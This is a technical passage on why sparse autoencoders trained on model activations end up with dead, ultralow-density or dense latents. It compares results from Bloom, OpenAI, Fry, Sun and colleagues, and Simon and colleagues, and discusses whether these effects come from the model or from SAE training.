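The SAEs in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* read the residual stream, the vector to which every layer of a language model adds its output. Bloom trained one SAE at the input of each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, using 300 million tokens of web text and an L1 penalty for each. Each SAE had 24,576 latents, 32 per residual stream dimension. He kept the pre-encoder bias of the 2023 design.

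In layers 0 to 3, between 80% and 86% of the latents were alive. The share rose to 98% in layer 4 and 100% from layer 6 on. In layer 0, where the residual stream holds only the input embeddings, about 4,900 latents were dead.

Why the lower layers did worse is unclear. Bloom passed on one explanation from Georg Lang. If activations grow by a factor α, the squared error grows by α² but the L1 penalty only by α. Activations in GPT-2 do grow from layer to layer, and Bloom used the same L1 coefficient everywhere, so the penalty should have had less relative weight in later layers. But his code divided the squared error by a measure of the activations' size. One reader took this measure to be the variance, which would give the penalty more relative weight in later layers. Another noticed a square root, which would make the two terms grow by the same factor. Another possibility raised in the comments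 is that later layers have more to represent.

Bloom considered the density histogram one of the most important things to get right when tuning an SAE, and he drew a guide to reading it. The guide gives a healthy range of −5 or −4 to −3 and marks two faults outside it. A large spike of dead latents means that the L1 penalty is too strong. Too many latents above −2 means that it is too weak. These dense latents greatly improve the reconstruction but are generally uninterpretable. Weakening the penalty reduces the number of dead latents but produces more dense ones, and Bloom described avoiding both as "a bit of an art form".

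The guide has no category for an ultralow-density cluster. It covers latents that never fire and latents that fire too often, and someone who judged latents only by their position on the histogram could miss a cluster. The rare latents in Nanda's replication mostly had densities between −4.5 and −4, inside the healthy range. They stood out because they formed a separate peak and shared an encoder direction.

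Some informal evidence suggests that Bloom's SAEs had no group like the left-hand peak of Anthropic's run A/16. A reader who had browsed the published displays of latents found none of very low density and asked whether Bloom had filtered them out. The reply was that the 3.1 million tokens used for the displays had contained at least some activating text for all the rarer latents. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ would fail to fire in a sample of that size 73% of the time, so a large group at that density would have left many displays empty. A latent at 10⁻⁶ would fail to fire only 4% of the time, so the displays are weaker evidence about that range.

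Bloom's short training run also makes the comparison with 2023 harder. If rare latents are slowly dying, their density is roughly inversely proportional to the length of training. Anthropic trained on 27 times as many examples, so a group that reached a log density of −7 in its SAEs would have reached only about −5.6 in Bloom's, much closer to the main peak.

### A bug and a smaller SAE

At first Bloom attributed his low number of dead latents largely to ghost grads, Anthropic's method for reviving them. The day after he published, he reported that someone had found an error in his implementation. Anthropic's method takes the exponential of a dead latent's pre-activation, but Bloom's code applied a ReLU first. A dead latent's pre-activation is negative, so the ReLU made it zero and the exponential then gave one, whatever the input. The ReLU also blocked the gradient to the encoder, so the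 extra loss could still change a dead latent's decoder direction but could not raise its pre-activation, which is necessary to revive it.

The SAEs were good anyway, and Bloom ran further tests to find out why. A week earlier, he had been training SAEs with about 50,000 latents on a billion tokens and resampling dead latents three times. Those runs took 20 hours. When he switched to ghost grads, he also halved the number of latents, and the new runs took three hours. His tests showed that the later layers had few dead latents because the SAEs were smaller, and he wrote that cutting the width had "obscured the buggy implementation". A corrected version of ghost grads reduced the number of dead latents further.

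Two other changes may have helped. Bloom's mentor Arthur Conmy had found that raising the learning rate gradually at the start kept alive latents that otherwise died early, and Bloom saw a fairly large effect on his histograms. Bloom had also begun initializing the decoder bias at the geometric median of the activations, and in some of his finished SAEs the bias was still close to that point. The February 2024 explanation of the shared encoder direction depends on a gap between the decoder bias and the usual activations, and a bias that stays near the centre of the data should leave a smaller gap. Bloom did not test either change separately, and he did not report how similar his rarest latents' encoder directions were.

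The effect of width fits what Anthropic saw in its widest SAEs. It also makes a clean histogram hard to interpret. If a training recipe can find 24,000 useful latents in some layer, an SAE with 25,000 latents would look almost perfect and one with 50,000 would look half wasted, even with the same language model and recipe.

Another researcher counted 54% of the layer 1 SAE's latents as alive, compared with Bloom's 83%, probably because the researcher used only 8,192 tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 10,000 tokens has a 44% chance of not firing in a sample that small.

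### TopK and the AuxK loss

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* replaces the L1 penalty with TopK, an activation function that keeps the *k* largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. L0 is therefore fixed at *k*, and the main loss is the squared error alone. In the February explanation, the L1 penalty silenced latents before they had learned anything useful. Latents can still die without that penalty, because a latent that never ranks among the top *k* gets no gradient. In a test on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents, up to 90% were dead without preventive measures.

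Gao and colleagues took two measures against this. They started each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, as Anthropic did in its April recipe at about the same time. They also added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, with the same purpose as ghost grads. If *e* is the error left by the SAE, the full loss is

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert_2^2, \qquad e = x-\hat{x}$$

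where *ê* is an attempt to reconstruct the error from dead latents only, usually the 512 with the largest pre-activations, and α is typically 1/32. There is no exponential. A dead latent in this group gets an ordinary gradient that teaches it to supply what the living latents have missed. Because the calculation reuses the encoder's output, it adds only about 10% to the cost of training, while ghost grads roughly doubled it.

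With either measure in place, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. The researchers attributed most of the improvement to combining the two. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of its latents were dead. The 90% and the 7% come from different language models and SAEs of different widths, so the gap between them is not an exact estimate of the combined effect. The 7% is more impressive because it comes from the wider SAE, and dead latents usually become more common as SAEs get wider. Anthropic's SAE with 34 million latents also started with matching encoder and decoder directions but had no auxiliary loss, and 65% of its latents were dead.

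### A single peak and a floor

Gao and colleagues measured densities over 15 million tokens and did not find the multiple modes that Bricken and colleagues had seen. The log densities had a roughly Gaussian distribution. They also measured each latent's average squared activation, which approximates how much the reconstruction error would grow without that latent. The logarithm of this quantity looked more like a Laplace distribution, which also has a single peak but is sharper and has heavier tails. The rare latents found in 2023 were a large group that contributed almost nothing, so a similar group might have formed a separate peak in this distribution too.

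The single peak's position depends on the SAE's width. Since L0 is *k*, the average density is *k* divided by the number of latents. With *k* at 32, the average is about 10⁻³ for 32,768 latents and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for 2 million, a shift of 1.8 units to the left on the log axis with no change to the language model. Gao and colleagues found that the most common density also fell with width. A fixed healthy range therefore cannot suit every SAE, and Bloom had said that his range would vary with the model and the size of the SAE.

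The OpenAI researchers pointed out that AuxK affects the left tail. They count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens, and only dead latents receive the AuxK gradient, which pushes them to fire more. AuxK therefore leaves a latent with a density of 10⁻⁶ alone, but acts on one at 10⁻⁷ about 37% of the time and on one at 10⁻⁸ about 90% of the time. The researchers called 10⁻⁷ "in some sense the minimum density", although they noted that the small coefficient on the AuxK loss might let some latents have lower densities.

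The left-hand peak of A/16 was at about 10⁻⁷. An SAE trained with AuxK would be unlikely to keep a large group of latents there, whatever the activations contained, so the missing peak at that density is weak evidence about the language model. The result is more informative about a cluster like Nanda's, because his rare latents fired hundreds of times as often as a latent at the floor and AuxK would almost never have applied to them. A group like that would have had to disappear for some other reason, such as the lack of an L1 penalty or the initialization of the encoder and decoder with matching directions.

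A histogram with a single peak can also include meaningless latents. Most latents in OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small seemed interpretable, even on randomly chosen activations. But Gao and colleagues wrote that a large fraction of the random activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have one clear meaning. An auxiliary loss can make a latent fire on reconstruction error even when that error contains no concept.

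### Dense latents in OpenAI's SAEs

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also looked at the densest latents, which appear on the right-hand side of their histograms. They repeatedly found the same ones in SAEs that they had trained in different ways on one layer of GPT-2 small. The two densest tracked position in the text. One fired on about 40% of tokens and grew more active towards the end of a passage, and the other fired on about 35% and grew more active towards the beginning. Another, with a density of about 30%, responded most strongly to the first token. A latent that fired on about 20% of tokens responded most strongly to repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess moves.

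These latents recur across SAEs, as Nanda's shared direction did, but a reader can also state and check their meanings, which makes them much better candidates for something the language model represents. Even so, the ten densest latents often included pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, and the less dense member of a pair always seemed uninterpretable. The researchers conjectured that the less dense latent was a symptom of imperfect training and served to cancel its partner's unwanted activations. A histogram would show both latents as dense.

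Changing *k* alone reshaped the right-hand side of the histogram, where dense latents appear. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. At *k* = 512, the SAEs learned many dense latents that were noticeably harder to interpret, a change that began at around *k* = 256. An SAE that may use hundreds of latents per token can reconstruct the activations fairly well from the few hundred directions along which they vary most, without finding sparse concepts.

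### A cluster in an image model

Fry's SAE is the clearest sign that the cluster persisted beyond the 2023 set-ups. Fry trained it on activations from one layer of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and captions to give matching pairs similar vectors. CLIP's image half is a transformer that cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. An extra "class token" gathers information about the whole picture. The activations came from this token's residual stream, on images from ImageNet, a dataset of about a million training pictures in 1,000 categories.

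He built on Bloom's code and used the same learning rate and L1 coefficient. He also used ghost grads, warmed up the learning rate, and initialised the decoder bias at the geometric median. His SAE had 65,536 latents and explained 86% of the variance in the activations, with an average of 26 latents active per image. Many latents had a recognisable subject, such as animals eating other animals or things connected with Italy.

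But the vast majority of the latents were in a different group. Fry plotted each latent's density, its average activation, and how mixed the ImageNet categories were among the pictures that activated it. Average activation separated the two groups most sharply. Latents in the larger group fired on pictures from apparently random categories and, as in Nanda's SAE, had very similar encoder directions. Fry did not describe their decoder directions. In a second SAE with 16,384 latents, he found one picture that activated 6,458 of them, or 39%, about 250 times the average number per picture.

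These latents were rare, but not as rare as those in A/16. Every latent fired at least once on the 524,288 pictures that Fry sampled, so none had a measured density below about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The groups in Fry's, Nanda's and Anthropic's SAEs all lack meaning, and in at least Fry's and Nanda's, the latents within each group share an encoder direction. The groups' densities range over several units of the log axis.

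Fry suspected that his SAE was too wide, but the one with a quarter as many latents gave very similar results. His main explanation was that ImageNet is narrow, with 118 categories of dog alone, so a fairly small number of directions may be enough to reconstruct most of what CLIP computes for it. The remaining latents would have nothing useful to learn, which fits the dying-latent hypothesis. Fry planned to repeat the experiment on a much larger set of images.

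The February explanation accounts less easily for the shared direction, because it relied on individual MLP neurons that are almost always near zero. Entries of the residual stream combine the outputs of many neurons and need not behave like that. But the mechanism may be more general. Each time training lowers a useless latent's activation, it changes the encoder vector by a negative multiple of the centred activation. If the centred activations average to some vector *m* instead of zero, these changes add up along −*m* for every useless latent, whether or not any single entry is usually near zero. This extends the February explanation, and Fry did not compare the shared direction with the average activation.

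### What a missing mode can prove

The four sets of SAEs differ in almost everything that might matter:

| | Activations | Sparsity rule | Latents | Training examples | Rescue of dead latents | Separate rare group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | MLP neurons, one-layer language model | L1 | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion tokens | resampling | yes, in many runs |
| Bloom | residual stream, GPT-2 small | L1 | 24,576 | 300 million tokens | faulty ghost grads | none mentioned |
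| Gao and colleagues | residual stream, GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | TopK | 2,048 to 16 million | up to 40 billion tokens | AuxK | none found |
| Fry | residual stream, CLIP | L1 | 16,384 and 65,536 | ImageNet, about 1 million pictures | ghost grads | yes, most latents |

No other column in the table explains the last one by itself. Fry's SAEs had the cluster despite being trained on the residual stream instead of MLP neurons. They also had it despite using ghost grads, although Fry's copy of the code may still have contained Bloom's error. Bloom's SAEs and Fry's both used an L1 penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the difference between them. Width alone cannot explain it either, because Fry's smaller SAE had fewer latents than any of Bloom's. The remaining possibilities are that the model or the data made the difference, or that Bloom's SAEs contained a group of rare latents that nobody noticed.

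A histogram with one peak can still contain two groups of latents. If 90% of latents have log densities centred on −4 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the other 10% are centred on −5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the combined histogram rises smoothly to a single peak, and the smaller group only thickens the left-hand slope. Neither Bloom nor the OpenAI researchers reported the encoder biases and dot products that Bricken and colleagues used to separate overlapping clusters.

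Despite these gaps, the OpenAI result counts against the idea that the 2023 cluster was a distinct class of rare concepts. If language models generally had such a class, SAEs with millions of latents should have contained more of it, at least at densities above the floor of 10⁻⁷. Instead, their density histograms had a continuous left tail. But OpenAI used GPT-4 and GPT-2 small, whereas the cluster appeared in one-layer models, and nobody retrained an SAE on one of those models with TopK and AuxK.

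Gao and colleagues trained baseline SAEs with ReLU, an L1 penalty and four rounds of resampling on the same layer of GPT-2 small as their TopK SAEs, and these baselines had few dead latents. They did not report a density histogram of the two designs side by side, which would have shown whether the older design still produced a second peak on that layer.

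## 2025 and 2026: artifact or property of the model

In 2023, Anthropic and Nanda disagreed about whether an odd group of latents comes from the language model or from the way the SAE learns. The dense latents in OpenAI's histograms raised the same question. A 2025 study tested this for dense latents by deleting part of the activations and retraining the SAE. A 2026 study investigated why one SAE design loses most of its latents on some models and almost none on others.

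### Dense latents in opposite pairs

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Xiaoqing Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's smaller models. These SAEs are trained on the residual stream and have about 16,000 latents each. For the retraining experiment, the researchers trained their own TopK SAEs on a billion tokens of web text.

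OpenAI's researchers had noticed that the densest latents often included pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. Sun and colleagues measured this for every latent. If *w*ᵢ is the encoder direction of latent *i* and *d*ᵢ its decoder direction, the latent's score is

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

If another latent is nearly opposite in both directions, the two negative similarities multiply to a score near 1. A near-duplicate would also score high, but the researchers found none. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 small and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

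The rare latents of 2023 would score close to zero, at about 0.07 in Nanda's SAE. Two of them there have encoder directions with a similarity of about 0.9, but their decoder directions are nearly random, and the best match for one random direction among 9,800 others in 2,048 dimensions is about 0.08. Both members of a dense pair detect and reconstruct the same line in activation space, whereas the rare latents detect nearly the same direction but add unrelated ones to the reconstruction.

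Pairs form because a latent's activation can't be negative. Suppose a quantity in the model is spread evenly between −1 and 1. A single latent could represent it if the decoder bias supplied −1 and the latent added between 0 and 2, for an average activation of 1. Two opposite latents with the bias at 0 would have an average total activation of only 0.5, which halves the L1 penalty. If the quantity is instead 0 on 90% of tokens and 1 on the rest, one latent has an average activation of 0.1, and adding a second would not reduce the penalty.

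In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proved a general version for data that vary along a single line. Under a weak L1 penalty, the best SAE uses one latent if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, and two opposite latents otherwise. It never needs a third, even if some values form a separate clump far from the others. The proof assumes an ideal encoder, so it applies only loosely to real SAEs, but it fits the observation that dense latents rarely fire on more than half of tokens. At least for SAEs with an L1 penalty, it also counts against OpenAI researchers' conjecture that the less dense latent in a pair is a symptom of imperfect training, because the pair is the best solution. On this account, the line comes from the activations and the SAE's design causes the pairing.

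### Two removal experiments

To test whether dense latents come from the activations, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed the part of every activation vector that lay in that subspace and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of latents that were not dense. They ran the experiment with SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

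The new SAEs learned almost no dense latents when the dense subspace was missing, and many more in the control. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 steps and did not fall with longer training, whereas Anthropic had found that longer training killed more of the ultralow-density latents.

Nanda's 2023 attempt to get rid of the rare cluster, by forcing a new SAE's weights to be orthogonal to the shared encoder direction, had ended differently:

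| | Rare latents, 2023 | Dense latents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers excluded | one direction, the average encoder direction of the rare latents | the whole subspace of the dense latents |
| Where they excluded it | the SAE's weights, at every training step | the activations, before training |
| Control | none | a subspace from the same number of ordinary latents |
| Result | a new rare cluster around a different direction | almost no dense latents |

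Excluding a direction from the weights should affect the latents in much the same way as deleting it from the activations, because in both cases the latents can neither respond to the direction nor help reconstruct it. The number of dimensions removed matters more. About a hundred latents are dense in the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 25, so the 2025 experiment probably deleted dozens of dimensions, whereas the 2023 experiment excluded only one. If Sun and colleagues had deleted only one direction, they would presumably have lost one pair of dense latents and kept the rest.

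Even so, the results support different conclusions. A similar rare group formed without the original direction, so the group did not depend on that direction. Training could have made new dense latents from the remaining dimensions but mostly did not, so the dense latents depended on the deleted subspace.

In the 2025 experiment, deleting the dense latents' subspace probably removed more variation in the activations than the control did, because dense latents tend to account for more of that variation than ordinary ones. A control that removed the same amount of variation would have shown whether the effect is specific to dense directions.

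Deletion experiments of this kind can show that an effect depends on part of the activations, but not that the language model uses that part. The Anthropic explanation of February 2024 traced the shared encoder direction to quiet neurons, which receive a constant input because of the pre-encoder bias. If that is right, deleting the quiet neurons from the activations should remove the shared direction too, although the rare latents should still form because the L1 penalty would still silence them. The shared direction would then pass the same test as the dense latents, even if the language model never used it. Testing whether the model uses the deleted part requires changing the model's activations and measuring how its predictions change.

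### Does the language model use the dense directions?

A language model multiplies its last residual stream vector by a matrix to get scores for the next token, and some directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on those scores. Sun and colleagues linked some dense latents to these directions. In the layer 25 SAE, only 0.4% of latents put more than a fifth of their encoder weight on ten such directions. Three-quarters of those latents were dense, and these dense ones made up 40% of all the SAE's dense latents. The text that activates them shows no clear pattern.

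One pair of these latents closely tracked the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. When the researchers removed the pair's direction from the residual stream, the entropy fell. This is likely because the model rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before computing the token scores, so extra length in a direction that doesn't directly affect the scores shrinks everything else and makes the predictions less confident. When the researchers froze the rescaling, removing the direction had much less effect, as expected if this explanation is right. Other latents of the same type changed the entropy very little.

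Nanda's search for a meaning would probably have missed a direction like this one, because he looked at activating texts and the tokens a direction promotes. He also deleted the rare latents from the SAE, but that shows only that the SAE works without them. He did not report removing the shared direction from the language model's activations, which would be the closest counterpart to the entropy experiment.

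Some dense latents in the middle layers seem to change meaning with the context. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along these directions while it continued a text, then asked another language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The judge called 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The directions affect what the model writes, but a single label for each latent would be misleading.

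The researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspected that some were noisy mixtures of sparse concepts, and that others spanned the right subspace without lining up with the directions the model uses. An earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), reported that the subspace stayed the same when the SAE's random seed changed, but the individual latents did not. Nanda's rare latents also kept their average direction across seeds, so this stability does not distinguish the dense latents from the rare ones.

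Other researchers have removed dense latents by changing the SAE. In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025), Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a penalty on high-frequency latents. A reader objected that these latents might be basis directions for a dense subspace. In that case, the penalty would split something real into less frequent pieces, which might make the SAE easier to interpret but less faithful. The researchers replied that something like this was quite plausible. They had published the penalty as an idea for others to build on and did not claim that it was better than standard training.

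Their answer also affects how to interpret the disappearance of the ultralow-density cluster. A training change that removes a group of latents from the histogram does not show that the group was an artifact, because the right penalty can remove latents that represent something real. The evidence that the cluster is an artifact is its scattered decoder directions and its small contribution to the reconstruction.

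Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, hypothesised that activations have a low-dimensional dense component that matters to the model but does not suit a sparse dictionary, and that this component is a major source of dense latents. They proposed keeping it but handling it separately, with a small linear network that sits beside the SAE and does not have to be sparse.

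### Why some models leave most latents dead

SAEs trained with the same settings and extra losses had almost no dead latents on GPT-2, but 72% of their latents were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In ESM3, a protein model, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer. Simon and colleagues traced the difference to the average activation vector.

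In the models with many dead latents, a few entries of the activation vector are large and nearly constant on every token. Let μ be the average activation vector, and let σ be the vector of standard deviations, one for each entry, across tokens. Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

A γ of 15 means the constant part of the activations is 15 times as large as the typical variation from token to token. On real data, the researchers first scale every token's activations to a common size, because a few tokens with very large activations would otherwise inflate σ and hide the problem.

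At the start of training, before any bias has changed, a latent with encoder direction *w* has the pre-activation

$$w\cdot x = \underbrace{w\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every token, and only the signal depends on the text. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large entry gets a shift of 10, so it fires on every token. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets a shift of −10 and never fires. The random starting weights therefore determine which latents can respond to the input.

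The share of latents that never fire for this reason follows from a short calculation. For random encoder directions in *d* dimensions, the shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√*d*, and the signal has a typical standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√*d*. Over 100,000 tokens, the largest signal a latent sees is about 4.26 standard deviations. A latent is therefore dead if its shift is more negative than −4.26‖σ‖/√*d*, which happens with probability

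$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *t*. The number of dimensions cancels out. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, so the formula gives Φ(−0.284), or 39%. At a γ of 1 it gives one latent in 100,000, and for very large γ it approaches 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean.

These latents differ from the rare latents at the left edge of a density histogram, whose measured state depends heavily on the sample. If we test AlphaFold3's latents on a million tokens instead of 100,000, the 4.26 becomes 4.75 and the predicted share falls only from 39% to 38%, because most of these latents are too far below zero to fire even on a larger sample.

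A TopK SAE loses many more latents. A latent with a positive pre-activation still has to rank among the top *k*, and when γ is high, the latents with the largest shifts fill the top *k* on every token. With *k* = 64 and 8,192 latents, the formula becomes Φ(2.42 − 4.26/γ), which gives 98% for AlphaFold3, matching the share Simon and colleagues measured.

They then tested γ on 454 combinations of model and layer, from 19 language, image, protein and DNA models. At initialisation, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for latents whose pre-activation is always negative and 0.89 for those that lose the TopK competition. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the combinations in the same order. The formula sometimes predicts too many dead latents, because real signals can have unusually large peaks. In one ESM3 layer, the largest signal was typically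 8 standard deviations, almost twice what the bell curve implies, and some latents with strongly negative shifts still fired.

### Subtracting the mean

If the shift causes the deaths, subtracting the mean from the activations should prevent them. Simon and colleagues did this by starting the decoder bias at the centre of the data. Before the change, 83% of latents on ESM3 and 98% on AlphaFold3 were dead at initialisation. Afterwards, almost none were dead on ESM3 and fewer than 5% on AlphaFold3, without any extra loss to revive latents.

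In principle, the SAE could learn the right bias, but this takes too long when γ is high. On three real models, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 steps. The latents learn to supply the constant part much sooner, because a tiny change in a weight has a large effect when the input is large. After that, little error remains to train the bias. OpenAI's AuxK loss doesn't help latents whose pre-activations are always negative, because it applies a ReLU to the pre-activations first.

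Subtracting the mean also gave better latents. On ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 latents recovered 100 of 187 known biological concepts after centring. Without centring, an SAE four times as wide recovered 73. The main exception was Evo1, a DNA model, where 73% of latents remained dead at initialisation. Four directions out of 4,096 account for 99% of the variance in its activations, so the few latents that line up with them are selected nearly every time.

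The choice of centre to subtract from the activations can also matter. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with extreme activations pull the mean far from the typical token. On one layer of the image model DINOv3-B, subtracting the mean raised the share of dead latents from 58% to 92%, while subtracting the geometric median reduced it to zero.

### How this relates to the 2023 cluster

Both the 2023 cluster and the deaths in Simon and colleagues' SAEs involve a constant input to the encoder. If *b* is the decoder bias, which these SAEs subtract from their input, the full pre-activation is

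$$w\cdot(\mu-b) + w\cdot(x-\mu) + b_e$$

The constant part depends on the gap between the mean and the decoder bias. In Simon and colleagues' uncentred SAEs, *b* starts at zero, so the gap starts out equal to the mean. Bricken and colleagues started *b* at the geometric median in 2023, so their latents should have been almost free of this problem at the start. Simon and colleagues later used the same initialization to prevent outlier-induced deaths.

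The effects also look different. A large gap at initialisation kills latents immediately, whatever the sparsity rule, and leaves their encoder directions almost random. If all the latents with a negative shift died in a space of 2,048 dimensions, their average cosine similarity with the mean would be about −0.02, and they would be nearly at right angles to each other. Nanda's rare latents had similarities above 0.95 with their average direction, so something during training must have aligned them. They also kept firing occasionally, while latents that die at initialisation appear in the spike at zero density.

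Simon and colleagues also saw latents die gradually under an L1 penalty, which is a separate process. They trained centred ReLU SAEs on Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. No latents were dead at the start, but about 80% died during training with the strongest penalty. This supports the February explanation of why the rare latents existed, and it means that careful centring would probably not have prevented them. The experiment does not test the explanation of their shared direction, because the researchers reported only how many latents died.

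The proposed remedies are compatible if the aim is to make the encoder's constant input small. Anthropic stopped subtracting the decoder bias from the encoder's input, while Simon and colleagues recommend starting that bias at the median. For quiet neurons, subtracting a nonzero bias creates the constant input. In AlphaFold3, the activations have a huge mean, and the whole constant remains if no bias is subtracted.

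A constant input can also create dense latents, because a latent that points along an uncorrected mean fires on nearly every token. The workshop paper found that dense latents resemble the SAE's bias vector unusually closely, so some of them may be providing an offset that the bias should have provided. A constant input can't explain the opposite pairs. The workshop paper reports that the two members never fire together, so which one fires must depend on something that varies from token to token.

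### Why the answer can be both

Simon and colleagues' results show that whether latents die can depend on both the model and the SAE. With one SAE design, the number of dead latents varies enormously between GPT-2 and AlphaFold3, so the activations matter. On AlphaFold3's activations alone, it varies just as much depending on where the decoder bias starts, so the training matters too. It makes little sense to divide the 98% into a share caused by the model and a share caused by the SAE, because neither produces the dead latents alone.

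The 2023 disagreement has the same structure. Bricken and colleagues called the cluster an artifact of training, while Nanda thought its shared direction was a property of the model. If the February explanation is right, both were correct, because the shared direction depended on the model's quiet neurons as well as the SAE's L1 penalty and pre-encoder bias. It is still unclear whether the language model uses that direction. There is direct evidence of such use only for some of the dense latents.

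Even ordinary latents are rare partly because of the SAE. Dorrell explains why an L1 penalty favours increasingly specialised latents when the SAE is wide enough. Suppose two latents at right angles are active on a token with activations of 3 and 4. Together they add a vector of length 5 to the reconstruction and 7 to the penalty. A single latent pointing along that vector would add only 5 to the penalty. With enough latents, an optimal solution is to give every training example its own latent, which fires on that example alone. The left tail of a density histogram can therefore grow as the SAE gets wider, even if the language model has no rare concepts. This does not explain the 2023 cluster, whose latents incurred unnecessary penalty.

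The training text shapes the latents too. Dorrell derived conditions that the latents of an optimal SAE must satisfy, including that no latent fires only when another is active. He tested them on one of Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small. None of 14 million pairs of latents broke the conditions on the kind of web text used to train the SAE, but some did on French and German text and on computer code. In code, one latent that responded to islands and beaches in web text fired inside nested indentation, and only where a latent for stray spaces was active.
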